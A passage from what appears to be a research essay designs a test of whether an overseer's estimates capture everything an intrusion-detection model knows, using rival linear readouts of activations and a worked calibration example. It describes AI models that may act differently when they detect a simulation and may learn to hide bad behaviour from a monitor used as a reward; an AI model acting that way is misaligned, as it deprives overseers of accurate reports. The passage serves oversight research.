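A rival team would then try to show that the model knew something she didn't. They would get the true answers to a separate set of questions and use them to look for a simple readout, such as a weighted sum of the model's activations, that predicts the truth. The readout has to be simple because a large network trained on the answers might detect the intruders on its own, and the experimenters would wrongly credit the model with that knowledge.

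Suppose the overseer answers 0.7 to 1,000 of the questions, and the rivals' readout divides them into two halves:

| Rivals' readout | Questions | Overseer's answer | Answer is yes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 0.7 | 450 |
| Low | 500 | 0.7 | 250 |

The answer is yes in 700 of the 1,000 cases, so the overseer looks calibrated. But someone who also knew the readout would assign probabilities of 0.9 to the first half and 0.5 to the second. The overseer fails because the model contained information that she lacked. If the share were about 0.7 in both halves, she would pass for this readout. With 500 questions in each half, chance would typically move the share by about two percentage points, so a 40-point gap would be far too large to attribute to chance.

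Some questions should cover periods when intruders were inside the network but the logs looked normal. These cases correspond to the thief who deceives the camera in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, so the experimenters would score them separately and give the overseer no labelled examples of them. They should also run her tools on networks without intruders to count false reports, and vary how realistic the logs look in case the model behaves differently in an obvious simulation.

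The experimenters should then turn the model into an agent that defends the network, use the overseer's estimates as its reward, and repeat the whole test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that using a monitor as a training signal may teach a model to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. An overseer might pass the test when she only watches but fail once the agent has an incentive to hide things from her. The second case matters because Christiano's argument requires her to set the reward.

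Even if the overseer passed, this would show only that the rivals had found no simple readout that added to her answers. But the definition covers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs, including ones nobody has thought of. The experimenters could save the model, the record and the overseer's answers so that later teams with better tools could try again.
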